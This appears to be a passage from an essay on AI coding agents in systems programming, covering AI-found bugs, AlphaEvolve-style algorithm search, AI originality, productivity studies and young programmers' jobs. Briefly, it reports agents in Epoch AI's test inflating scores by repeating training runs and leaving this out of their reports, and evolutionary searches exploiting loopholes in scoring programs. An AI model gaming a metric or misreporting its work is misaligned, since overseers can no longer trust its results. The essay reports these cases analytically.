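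The LLVM-Bench results put rough numbers on this principle. LLVM has about 30,000 open issues. If somebody used the best agent in that test to send in a patch for every issue, 10.9 per cent would be right, or about 3,300. At half an hour per patch, maintainers would spend 15,000 hours reviewing them all. But only 18 per cent of that agent's patches gave a compiler that built. A contributor who discarded the rest would send about 5,400 patches, which would take 2,700 hours to review, and roughly three in five would be right. The real proportion would be lower, because open issues include many hard ones that nobody has fixed, and passing tests doesn't make a patch fit to merge. Still, most of the reviewing time would go on patches that contributors could have ruled out by automatically checking whether the compiler built.

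Curl, a program and library for transferring data, runs on billions of devices. In January 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's cash rewards for reports of security flaws. Fewer than one in twenty of the previous year's reports had described real flaws, and many were plausible but made up by a language model. Volunteers had to spend time disproving each false report.

Stenberg had also welcomed reports that came from AI. In autumn 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent in a long list of possible faults found with AI tools, and curl's developers fixed dozens of them. AI tools have also found faults in other established systems, including the Postgres bugs that Malis reported. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory error in SQLite, which the developers fixed before a release. In 2025, the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a place in the Linux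 kernel's file-sharing server where one thread could free a record that another was still using. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, fixed twelve vulnerabilities in its January 2026 release, all reported by Aisle, a company that sells AI security analysis.

These results are strong because experts had been reading and testing this code for decades. Bug reports are also easier for a project to use than patches. If a report includes an input that crashes the program, a maintainer can confirm the fault in minutes without trusting the person or agent that found it. A patch can't be checked as quickly, because the maintainer must be sure that it fixes the cause, doesn't affect distant code and will make sense to whoever works on it next. Agents can therefore report real bugs faster than maintainers can fix them. This has already happened to Linux developers with Syzbot, which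 has produced tens of thousands of reports without needing a language model.

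## Whether AI has produced new ideas in systems

An agent can find a bug in OpenSSL or repair a Linux driver without producing a new idea about encryption or kernels. Most of the work described so far is new only in the sense that nobody had written that code before. Lattner's doubts are about rarer kinds of novelty. One is a better solution to a stated objective, which AI has now produced many times. In 2026 AI also contributed ideas to the theory of algorithms that experts had sought for decades. Examples of AI creating new abstractions that other people build on are much harder to find.

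### Searching for a better rule

A data centre's scheduler decides which machine will run each job. Jobs need both processor cores and memory, so a machine that has run out of one can't use what remains of the other. AlphaEvolve, a system Google announced in May 2025, found a better rule for this decision. Google Cloud reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

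AlphaEvolve runs language models in a loop. An engineer supplies a working program and a function that scores any version of it. A model reads some earlier versions with their scores and proposes a changed one. The system automatically checks, runs and scores the new version (Google DeepMind, 2025). It keeps the better versions and uses some of them as starting points for further proposals. Engineers call this evolutionary code search because the models mutate the programs and the scores determine which versions are kept.

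The scheduling rule is short enough to work through by hand. Let c be the share of a machine's free cores that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine a penalty of

c + m + m/c + c/m

and the machine with the lowest penalty gets the job. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use up cores and memory at the same rate.

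Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 8 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.25 and the penalty is 2.5. Another has 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free, so c is 0.5, m is 0.0625, and the penalty is about 8.7. The job goes to the first machine, which has the lower penalty. Placing it on the second would leave 60 gigabytes of memory free with only 2 cores to use it.

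AlphaEvolve searched for a formula to rank the machines, and the one it found improved on what Google's engineers had before. But the engineers had already decided that a formula should do the ranking, which quantities should go into it, and how to simulate the result.

### Eleven problems at Berkeley

Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Berkeley later applied the same method to 11 research problems in computer systems (*Barbarians at the Gate*, 2025), mostly using OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve. Each search cost at most $20 and took at most 12 hours. Most of the resulting algorithms matched or beat the best one the team could find for comparison.

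One problem is how a customer with a deadline can use spot machines as much as possible without finishing late. Spot machines are spare capacity that cloud companies sell at a discount of 60 to 90 per cent but can take back at any moment. When a job falls behind a steady pace, the best published rule takes any spot machine available, even one that will be taken back within minutes. Each switch takes start-up time, so the job can restart repeatedly and make little progress. The evolved rule tracks how stable spot machines have been recently and waits for a reliable one if the deadline allows.

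The new rule saved 7 per cent more on average than the published one, and up to 16.7 per cent more on some workloads. Those averages slightly overstate the improvement, because the final scores include the 30 per cent of recorded workloads that the search used for feedback.

Another problem was to spread the parts of a large language model over many graphics processors (GPUs) so that none is overloaded. The search started from a program that took 540 milliseconds. An unpublished version from a leading laboratory took 19.6 milliseconds, and the evolved version took 3.7. Both fast versions deal out the parts in a zigzag. Suppose eight parts, with loads from 8 down to 1, are to be shared among four GPUs. The loads 8, 7, 6 and 5 go to GPUs one to four, and then 4, 3, 2 and 1 go to GPUs four to one, so every GPU gets a total of 9. If the second round also went from one to four, the totals would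 be 12, 10, 8 and 6.

The models had probably never seen the laboratory's code, so this is good evidence that a search can find a clever solution without copying that implementation. It is weaker evidence of a new idea, since sports leagues have long used the same order when teams choose players.

The search also rediscovered a published algorithm for ordering database transactions, which Cheng and colleagues think was probably in the models' training data. When the team relaxed the problem's constraints, the search found a new algorithm whose schedules were 34 per cent shorter than the published one's. The new algorithm sorts the transactions, tries each one in every position, and then swaps pairs. These are all textbook techniques, and the algorithm is slow, trying about 250,000 schedules in a single pass over 500 transactions. But nobody had published an algorithm for that version of the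 problem, and the search produced a good one in under two hours.

Some searches failed by exploiting loopholes in the scoring program or by fitting the sample workloads too closely. The Berkeley team had to notice this and rewrite the evaluation. People also chose every problem and built or borrowed every simulator. In the team's survey of 31 doctoral students, designing algorithms took 21.5 per cent of the time on a research project and evaluating them took 20.1 per cent. Even if a search did both instantly, a project would still take 58.4 per cent of the original time, making it at most 1.7 times as fast.

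### What 2026 added

Google DeepMind (2026) reported in May that AlphaEvolve had improved Spanner, one of Google's main databases. Spanner stores data in a log-structured merge tree. It writes new records to new files and later merges these into larger sorted ones, which means writing the same data again. AlphaEvolve's new rules for merging reduced the ratio of data written to data received by 20 per cent. If storing one gigabyte used to cause ten gigabytes of writing, it would now cause eight. AlphaEvolve also suggested compiler optimisations that cut the storage space software takes up by nearly 9 per cent.

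These are Google's figures for its own products, and Google now sells the system. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) announced its general release in July, but customers still had to supply a baseline algorithm and the goals. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) reports that other researchers have run similar searches on caching, video streaming and network congestion control.

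In all these searches, a person picks the part to be changed. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested four ordinary coding agents, including Codex with GPT-6 Astra. These agents could decide what to change. They had to write or improve solvers, which are programs that look for good answers to problems with too many possibilities to check them all. The problems included the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities), a factory scheduling problem, and three industrial problems from a research competition.

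The agents improved solvers that experts had written, and in several areas the gains carried over to cases the agents had not seen. Their improvement to EAX, a very strong travelling-salesman solver, was modest, no greater than a simple change to one of its settings would have produced. When they wrote solvers from scratch, the agents beat the human programs on factory scheduling but fell far behind mature solvers on the travelling salesman problem and two of the industrial problems.

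An expert solver contains many design decisions that took people years to get right. An agent that starts from one inherits them all, much as the agents that translated Bun inherited its architecture. This makes it hard to judge the agent's own contribution from the quality of the final program.

AI has done better in GPU programming. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that in January 2026 a system called TTT-Discover made a program used in protein prediction more than 15 per cent faster than the best human version. The engineers who had set the task found its strategy similar to that of the best people "but executed better". The essay contrasts this with deeper contributions from people, such as Muon, a method of adjusting a model's weights that cut the time to train a small model by 21 per cent. But Muon dates from October 2024, when agents could hardly have competed to discover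 it.

The most direct attempt to measure originality comes from AI research. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 327 human methods for six tasks, such as recognising birds in photographs and forecasting the weather. They divided each method into modules and recorded the choice made in each. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. For example, if an agent's method differs from a human one only in how it combines several predictions, the distance between them is one.

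Nearly half of the agents' methods had a distance of zero from some human method, and over 70 per cent had a distance of at most one. The paper's headline figure is 96.8 per cent, the share of the agents' methods that fell within the "human-derived" space of designs. This is weaker evidence against the agents' originality than it sounds, because when an agent made a choice that no person had made but that fitted an existing module, the team added the choice to the space and counted the method as inside it. The human methods all fell inside too, because the team had built the space from them. To find out whether people are more original, one could build the space from papers up to 2023 and see how many later human papers fit into it.

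The agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 trials, eight of them on the same task. Each trial allowed 24 hours on one GPU and ten submissions, far less than a research group would normally use.

### A theorem about spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that can join a group of towns. A standard method sorts all the possible links by length and adds them from the shortest up, skipping any that would close a loop. Sorting a billion links takes about 30 comparisons per link.

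Theorists wanted an algorithm that could find a minimum spanning tree in time proportional to the number of links. Cristian's *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* describes two that came close. One, from 1995, makes random choices and achieves that running time on average. The other, which Bernard Chazelle found in 2000, makes no random choices, but its running time includes an extra factor that grows with the network. This factor grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist.

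Removing that factor was "a huge open problem for decades", according to the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved it in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). They credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the proof, then simplify and clarify it.

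The proof is strong evidence that AI can produce new ideas in algorithms, because experts had read the same earlier papers for more than twenty years without finding it. The model also seems to have moved away from the centre of its training data, where no earlier solution existed.

The theorem changes very little for someone who needs a spanning tree. Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, explains that Khanna and colleagues proved a limit on the number of comparisons, and that earlier work by Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran turns this into a limit on running time. In 2002, Pettie and Ramachandran had published an algorithm that was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, though nobody knew how fast that was. The new theorem means that their algorithm runs in linear time. The constant factor could easily cancel out the improvement over Chazelle's algorithm,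 which is at most a factor of 4.

The first explicit constant was 944 comparisons per link. Sorting needs fewer than that unless the network has more than about 2⁹⁴⁴ links, and the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Within the same month, Bosagh Zadeh reduced the constant to 5.824 and proved that some networks need more than 1.641 comparisons per link. At 5.824, the method needs fewer comparisons than sorting once a network has about a hundred links. But these figures count only comparisons of cost and leave out the work between them, which may take most of the time in a real program. Somebody would have to write the program, measure it on real road maps and circuit layouts, and show that it beats the simple libraries people already use.

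AI also proved other famous conjectures that autumn, including the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses what Moshkovitz calls a "completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

### Tools whose design came from an agent

A tool would count against Lattner's view only if an agent supplied its central design and people other than its maker adopted it. No language, protocol, storage design or developer tool from 2025 or 2026 clearly meets both conditions, based on published research papers, company announcements and programmers' accounts. These sources would miss a tool used only inside one company, or one whose maker never explained where the design came from.

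Beads, a task tracker for coding agents, is probably the closest AI has come to producing a new idea in systems. The programmer Steve Yegge released it in October 2025 because agents kept losing their place in long plans. It stores an agent's tasks and their dependencies in the project's Git repository, so a new agent can continue where the last one stopped. Claude wrote the code, which Yegge says he has never read, and thousands of programmers have tried the tool. But Yegge chose the problem and worked on the tool in conversation with Claude, so it is hard to divide the credit between them. The parts were also familiar, since programmers have used task trackers for decades.

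The programming language Cursed is less clearly a new idea. Geoffrey Huntley ran Claude in a loop for about three months in 2025 and got a working compiler for it. He had asked for a language like Go with slang in place of the usual keywords, so most of its structure came from Go. Agents decided more of the design of the two small languages in TinyMonOS and the one that the Axon compiler translates, but no one outside those projects is known to have built on their languages.

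*AlphaLab* (2026) describes a system of agents that run their own optimisation experiments, and the division of labour behind it was the usual one. People conceived the core idea and architecture, then worked out the detailed design with help from models, which also wrote the experiment code. Carlini, Dix and Malis divided the work on their projects in roughly the same way.

The xv6 proof is the most informative case because the agents tried to choose an abstraction for the file system, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to replace it. But this was only one attempt at one kind of problem. The lack of a widely used agent-designed tool so far is also weak evidence that agents can't make one, since tools written by people have usually taken years to spread.

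### New tools in the hands of agents

Willison (2026), in *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, reports that coding agents can work well with tools too new to be in their training data. He tells an agent to read the help text of a tool he has just made, and the agent then uses it well. In a codebase with private or very recent libraries, agents study the existing examples, imitate them and test the result. Some programmers expected models to make new abstractions rarer by steering everyone towards tools common in their training data, but Willison writes that this no longer matches his experience.

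Willison's experience counts against a strong version of Lattner's claim that models follow the distribution of their training data. Agents can work with material outside that distribution once somebody shows it to them, so a new tool no longer needs years of public examples before agents can use it. But a programmer can learn to use Git in an afternoon without being able to invent it, so this is mainly evidence that agents can adopt new ideas, not that they can produce them.

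Agents may still seldom choose a new tool. Willison also cites a study by Edwin Ong and Alex Vikati, who ran more than 2,000 trials to test what Claude Code picks when left to itself. It strongly preferred building a component to adopting an existing product. When it did adopt something, it favoured a few established products, such as Stripe for payments. If other agents behave similarly, new tools will depend on people to select them.

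### A score without a discovery

According to Lattner, agents don't invent because invention gives them no measure of success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI describe a test in which agents had such a measure. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. It compared their results with a recent human method, unknown to either model, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

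Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much the technique slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from earlier methods available to Sol. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also raised their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If luck alone moves a score up or down by about one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. The models' reports barely mentioned these repeats, or left them out.

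GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before the group finished writing up the test. Their training data probably included the human method, but they still did not match its results, so part of the difficulty was making a known idea work. The comparison is also harsh, because Epoch AI chose a human project that had succeeded. Most research groups with 3,000 GPU-hours would not have produced anything as good either.

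Agents have beaten human researchers at a different task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train a model to show less deception, flattery or other faults that public benchmarks can measure. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and the agents ran on its Claude Opus 4.8. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours at the same task, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help.

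Each training run in that study took about half an hour on one GPU, so Epoch AI's allowance would have covered roughly 6,000 of them. Agents may do well when each attempt takes little time and compute, because a search can succeed even if most of its ideas are poor. They seem to do worse when the work requires judging which direction is worth a long effort. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies that support this view. Agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers and completed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

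### The wrong design, pursued for weeks

*LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems* (Goedecke, 2026), by a software engineer, gives an example of what can happen without any measure. A user wanted a tool to flag contradictions among an AI's stored memories. A language model can do this fairly well if a program simply sends it two memories and asks whether they conflict. The user's agent instead spent weeks translating the memories into formal logic so that a solver could compare them. When the user asked why the tool did not work, the agent immediately explained that the underlying problem had been unsolved for 130 years.

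Goedecke saw something similar while making a program that generates study cards. His agents kept trying to sort the cards by keyword when another call to a language model would have worked.

He considers three explanations. The first is that most training code was written before programs could call language models, but he doubts that this is enough, because agents don't stick to other outdated tools. The second is that models may rarely get to call other models during reinforcement learning. He favors the third, that agents are poor at software design, and he has seen them make bad choices in ordinary systems too. Some built complex schemes to keep copies of data in sync when slightly old data would have been fine.

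These are a few anecdotes, and nobody has counted how often agents choose well. But they fit Lattner's prediction closely, because the agents used older building blocks instead of calling a language model, the newest one widely used in software.

A simple test would probably have shortened the weeks of wasted work. If the user had written 50 pairs of memories and marked which pairs conflicted, the agent could have tested its logical system on them on the first day and seen it fail. That would have given the agent a reason to look for a better design, though it would not have suggested one.

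### Whether an invention can be measured

Lattner's argument predicts quite well where agents have succeeded. The scheduling formula, the spot-machine rule and Spanner's merging rules all came from searches that scored candidates automatically. Epoch AI's test suggests that automatic scoring may not be enough.

The spanning tree proof is the best evidence against his view. It had a clear goal, but no one could have written a test for the intermediate ideas. A proof can contain any number of invented objects, and they are worth keeping if the whole argument proves the theorem. The new code in the Unique Games proof is one such object. So an idea doesn't need its own test suite if it helps reach a goal that can be checked.

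Some foundational ideas in systems began in the same way. Patrick O'Neil and three colleagues published the log-structured merge tree in 1996, for databases that take in records much faster than they look them up. They wanted to reduce disk work, which they could calculate before anybody adopted the design. The tree later became the basis of many databases, including Spanner. An agent with the same goal and the same way of calculating disk work might, in principle, have found it. Thirty years later, AlphaEvolve improved the merging rules inside the tree. Finding a comparable replacement for the tree itself would be a far larger achievement, and the results of Lv and colleagues suggest that agents can't yet be relied on for designs of that size when they start from nothing.

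Other abstractions have no such goal. Lattner designed LLVM to suit languages that did not yet exist, so its value depended on uses he could not list. Neither a faster scheduling rule nor a proof is much evidence of whether agents could design something like it.

Researchers could test this by withholding some of the applications an interface must serve. They might collect twenty applications that store data in different ways, show ten of them to an agent, and ask for one storage interface to serve them all. Experienced designers would do the same task with the same ten. Engineers would then adapt the other ten applications to each interface and count how often they had to change the interface or work around it. If the agents' interfaces regularly needed fewer changes than the designers', that would be strong evidence against Lattner's claim about abstractions, even before anyone had adopted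 the interfaces.

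## What has happened to programmers' output and jobs

AI coding agents may already be changing programmers' jobs, whether or not they can invent designs. People who argue about this often measure different things: the amount of code written, the amount of useful work finished, or the number of programmers employed. A company could write twice as much code, finish 10 per cent more features and employ the same number of programmers, so any one of these measures is a poor guide to the others.

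Finished work is the hardest kind of output to measure. In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, the consultant James Shore (2026) defines productivity as the value a team produces divided by the money it spends. He adds that even a team's speed has no objective measure, because features and bugs come in no standard size. Researchers therefore have to use substitute measures, and much of the dispute is about which ones to trust.

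### Counting code

GitHub, the largest host of source code, belongs to Microsoft and sells coding agents, so it has an interest in showing that they are heavily used. Its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), reports record activity. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), people and agents pushed code to the site 17.9 billion times in the year to September, more than in 2024 and 2025 together. In September, agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone can review before merging. That was over 40 per cent of the total, up from 17 per cent in March.

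People seem to have started more pull requests too. Agents started 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March, so in March agents started roughly 18 million and people about 90 million. By September, people were starting as many as 165 million, although many of them will have used AI at a later stage.

Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that monthly commits rose sixfold, to 7.4 billion. Comparing GitHub's annual totals would exaggerate the growth. GitHub gave a total of 986 million commits for 2025 in *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*, and 34.3 billion for the latest year, which is 35 times as many. The two totals must count different things, because a sixfold rise to 7.4 billion implies about 1.2 billion commits in a single month of 2025, more than the total given for the entire year.

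AI laboratories often quote the share of their own code that AI writes, but even Cherny, whose agents write all of Claude Code, no longer finds that figure useful. It can't rise above 100 per cent, and it counts code the same way whether an engineer dictates an agent's every step or leaves the agent alone for a week.

None of these figures measures value. Even Jay Parikh, a Microsoft executive, said at GitHub's own conference that "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters." In *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding*, Greg Wilson (2026) points out that replacing 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clean ones is an improvement, but counts as a loss when output is measured in lines. FastRender had about 80 times as much code as a browser that displayed many of the same things.

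Less information is available about the software that other projects depend on. AI World counts contributions to repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation considers critical, such as Node.js and npm. Contributions written by people rose from about 300,000 to 400,000 within a few months, probably with some help from AI, then fell for two consecutive months starting in March 2026. Two months of decline are not enough to establish that agents are displacing people on these projects.

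### Timing people with and without AI

The best-known experiment on programmers' speed found that AI slowed experts down. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they were about to do on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, according to a later update (METR, 2026). The developers had predicted that AI would speed them up.

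METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were spreading. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18 per cent less time for the ten returning developers and 4 per cent less for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals include no difference.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they were holding back tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

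A few missing tasks of that sort can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take four hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 38 with it, a saving of 32 per cent. If the developer submits only the first nine, the experiment will show no saving.

However, the developer might never have spent 20 hours on the last task. In that case AI has added work that wouldn't otherwise exist, and that work may be worth far less than 18 hours of an expert's time. Some of METR's participants said they chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents. Similarly, Sumner would not have attempted the Bun translation by hand.

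The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others found it hard to report how long a task took, because they worked on something else while the agent was running.

The first trial had some of the same weaknesses. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The trial's 19 per cent slowdown may therefore have been too pessimistic even for its time. An outside reanalysis of the second experiment, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a 20 per cent speed-up under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, though its author doesn't present this as a best guess.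 The reanalysis had to infer the effect on missing tasks from the ones people submitted, so it can't rule out much larger gains on the missing ones.

METR avoided the problem in its November pilot by letting everybody use AI. But no group worked by hand, so the pilot measured only how much Fable 5 improved on Opus 4.6. The task, speeding up a script, also gave no advantage to people who know a large codebase well.

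### From more code to finished software

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) is the most informative study since METR's first trial, though it isn't a randomised experiment. It followed about 700,000 workers at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams.

They compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. If finished work grew by 10 per cent at the early adopters and 7 per cent at the others over the same months, they would attribute the difference of 3 percentage points to the tools. This is fair only if finished work would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that it would have, because companies vary a lot in how long they take to approve new software, for reasons that have little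 to do with how fast they are growing.

After companies adopted agents, their engineers added 30 per cent more lines of code and opened 23 per cent more pull requests. The companies completed only slightly more tasks and projects. That increase could be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent.

Most of the loss seems to have happened in code review, which took longer and involved more revisions and comments. Suppose a team submits 100 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 110. If agents raise submissions by 23 per cent, the team can finish only 110, and the queue grows by 13 every week. If each review also takes a tenth longer, the limit falls to 100, and the team finishes no more than it did before agents.

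Mert Demirer and two colleagues found the same pattern with larger numbers. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but started only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. More apps reached the app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Downloads can understate the quality of new apps, because people have limited time for them, however good they are. Downloads are also a poor test for systems software, because if a database uses half as much memory, its users benefit without downloading anything extra.

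Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, before Fable 5 existed. At that point agents were starting 17 per cent of GitHub's pull requests. Agents have since taken on more of the reviewing at some companies, which may have eased the bottleneck. It is likely to persist longest in software where mistakes do the most damage, such as kernels and databases.

*Remote Labor Index*, published by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, introduced a benchmark that tests agents without human colleagues on freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

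This is very fast progress on whole jobs, but few of those jobs resemble systems programming. Most are in fields such as design, video, architecture and games. A freelance project also usually ends when the client accepts it, whereas a database needs people to maintain it for years.

ProgramBench is closer to systems work, and no model scored above zero on it in the spring. EconoTimes reports that by late October the benchmark's results listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 18.5 per cent, which is 37 of the 200 programs. The percentage doesn't show whether those 37 included any of the large programs.

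### How the studies fare against Wilson's list

Wilson's twelve errors are common ways to misjudge whether AI tools help. They include timing artificial tasks, comparing a team before and after with no control group, asking developers how productive they feel, and comparing volunteers with people who chose not to use the tools. In one widely cited experiment, developers with GitHub Copilot finished a task 55 per cent faster, but the task was to write a small web server from scratch in an afternoon with no other duties. In another study, the developers who took up Copilot had been more active than those who didn't even before it arrived.

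| Evidence | Compared with | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's totals | Earlier months | Agents start over 40% of pull requests | Counts activity, whatever its value |
| METR, early 2025 | Tasks without AI | 19% slower | Old tools, some tasks withheld |
| METR, from August 2025 | Tasks without AI | 4% or 18% faster, possibly no change | Many developers and tasks missing |
| METR's November pilot | An older model | 1.8 times as fast | One script, nobody without AI |
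| Chen and Stratton | Companies that adopted late or never | 30% more code, at most 12% more finished work | Not randomised, ends in March 2026 |

Chen and Stratton avoid most of the errors. They have a comparison group, follow companies for years, and measure whole organisations as well as code. Their measure of finished work, the number of completed tickets, is still open to one objection on the list, because people can split a large ticket into several small ones or put more work into each. To check for this, they estimated how long an engineer would need for each ticket, and found that the average did not change after companies adopted AI.

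Wilson also warns against measuring a benefit while leaving out its drawbacks. In one analysis he cites, development sped up only temporarily in 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, but their code remained more complex. In another study he cites, of more than 300,000 commits by AI, over 15 per cent of the commits introduced at least one quality problem, and nearly a quarter of those problems remained long afterwards. For a program that people maintain for decades, the added complexity could easily matter more than a temporary gain in speed.

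Thom Holwerda, a technology writer, takes Wilson's list much further. In *Twelve ways to be wrong about “AI”-assisted coding*, Holwerda (2026) writes that every study in AI's favour commits at least one of the errors, and that nobody has ever used AI to make anything of value. The Rust version of Bun is a counterexample to the second claim, since it is plainly of value to Prisma. Wilson says that his list concerns how people assess AI, and that much of it would apply equally to older programming fashions. Flaws in a study weaken its evidence for a benefit, but they don't show that there is none. The flaws don't all favour AI either, as METR's missing tasks show. Wilson cites METR's 19 per cent slowdown but not the follow-up that METR had published three months earlier.

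### Young programmers' jobs

Companies that finish more work per programmer can employ fewer programmers or attempt more work. If 100 programmers complete 100 projects a year and agents let each of them complete a quarter more, the company can complete the same 100 projects with 80 programmers or keep all 100 and complete 125. Chen and Stratton found no change in employment that they could attribute to AI. They rule out agents reducing a company's total staff by more than 2.9 per cent, but a reduction of up to 13.8 per cent among its engineers would still fit their data.

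*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the largest study of young workers. It uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many American employers, and its sample has 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first published their results in August 2025 and extended them this August. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do, then divided the ranking into fifths.

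The sample showed no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers in the exposed occupations therefore had 19 per cent fewer jobs than if their employment had kept pace with that of their peers in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent a year earlier, and older workers had no comparable gap.

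The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. In occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment held steady or grew.

Software developers were among the worst affected at first. Sivan reports in a newsletter about the 2025 version that the number of American developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20 per cent between October 2022 and July 2025. Most of that fall came before coding agents could do much. By July 2025, METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experts down, had only just ended. AI might have replaced beginners' work while hindering experts, or employers might have stopped hiring because they expected better tools. Something other than AI may also have reduced the number of jobs.

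One possible cause is a slump in the technology industry. According to ADP Research, the United States already employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. Higher interest rates are another possible cause, since they make it harder for young companies to raise money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they exclude technology companies and computer occupations, or adjust for interest rates and remote work, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. These checks are good evidence that the pattern extends beyond programming, but weaker evidence about programmers, because a technology slump could explain their losses even if AI caused everyone else's.

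Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. In companies with records going back to 2018, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap shrank to 9 points. Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be affecting them because it is good at what universities teach. The economists can't separate these explanations with their data, and they describe their findings as early indicators that don't establish a cause.

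National surveys also show a gap, but it is smaller than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large companies. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), by the same economists, reports that this discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration, so it may matter less for programmers. Raw figures from the Census Bureau's administrative records broadly match the economists' figures by age and industry. Job advertisements are a less reliable guide than payrolls, because AI makes it easier for employers to advertise jobs they don't seriously mean to fill.

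These headline figures combine people who write kernels with people who write shopping sites. ADP's payroll records might make it possible to separate them, because its job codes follow the 2010 federal classification, which listed developers of systems software separately from developers of applications. The 2018 revision merged the two. Systems programmers could easily have fared differently. Their mistakes do more damage, which gives employers a reason to keep experienced people, but much of their work has the precise specifications and tests that agents need.

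### Where the next experts would come from

If employers hire fewer beginners for long enough, there will be fewer experts. This matters for systems software because people still choose the designs and review what agents write. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that reviewing depends on explanatory knowledge, such as how a program's algorithms, data structures and architecture interact. He compares this with a study that tested how well students could explain everyday devices such as a can opener, which people generally understand less well than they think. He adds that fluent code from a model makes the problem worse because it looks more trustworthy than it is.

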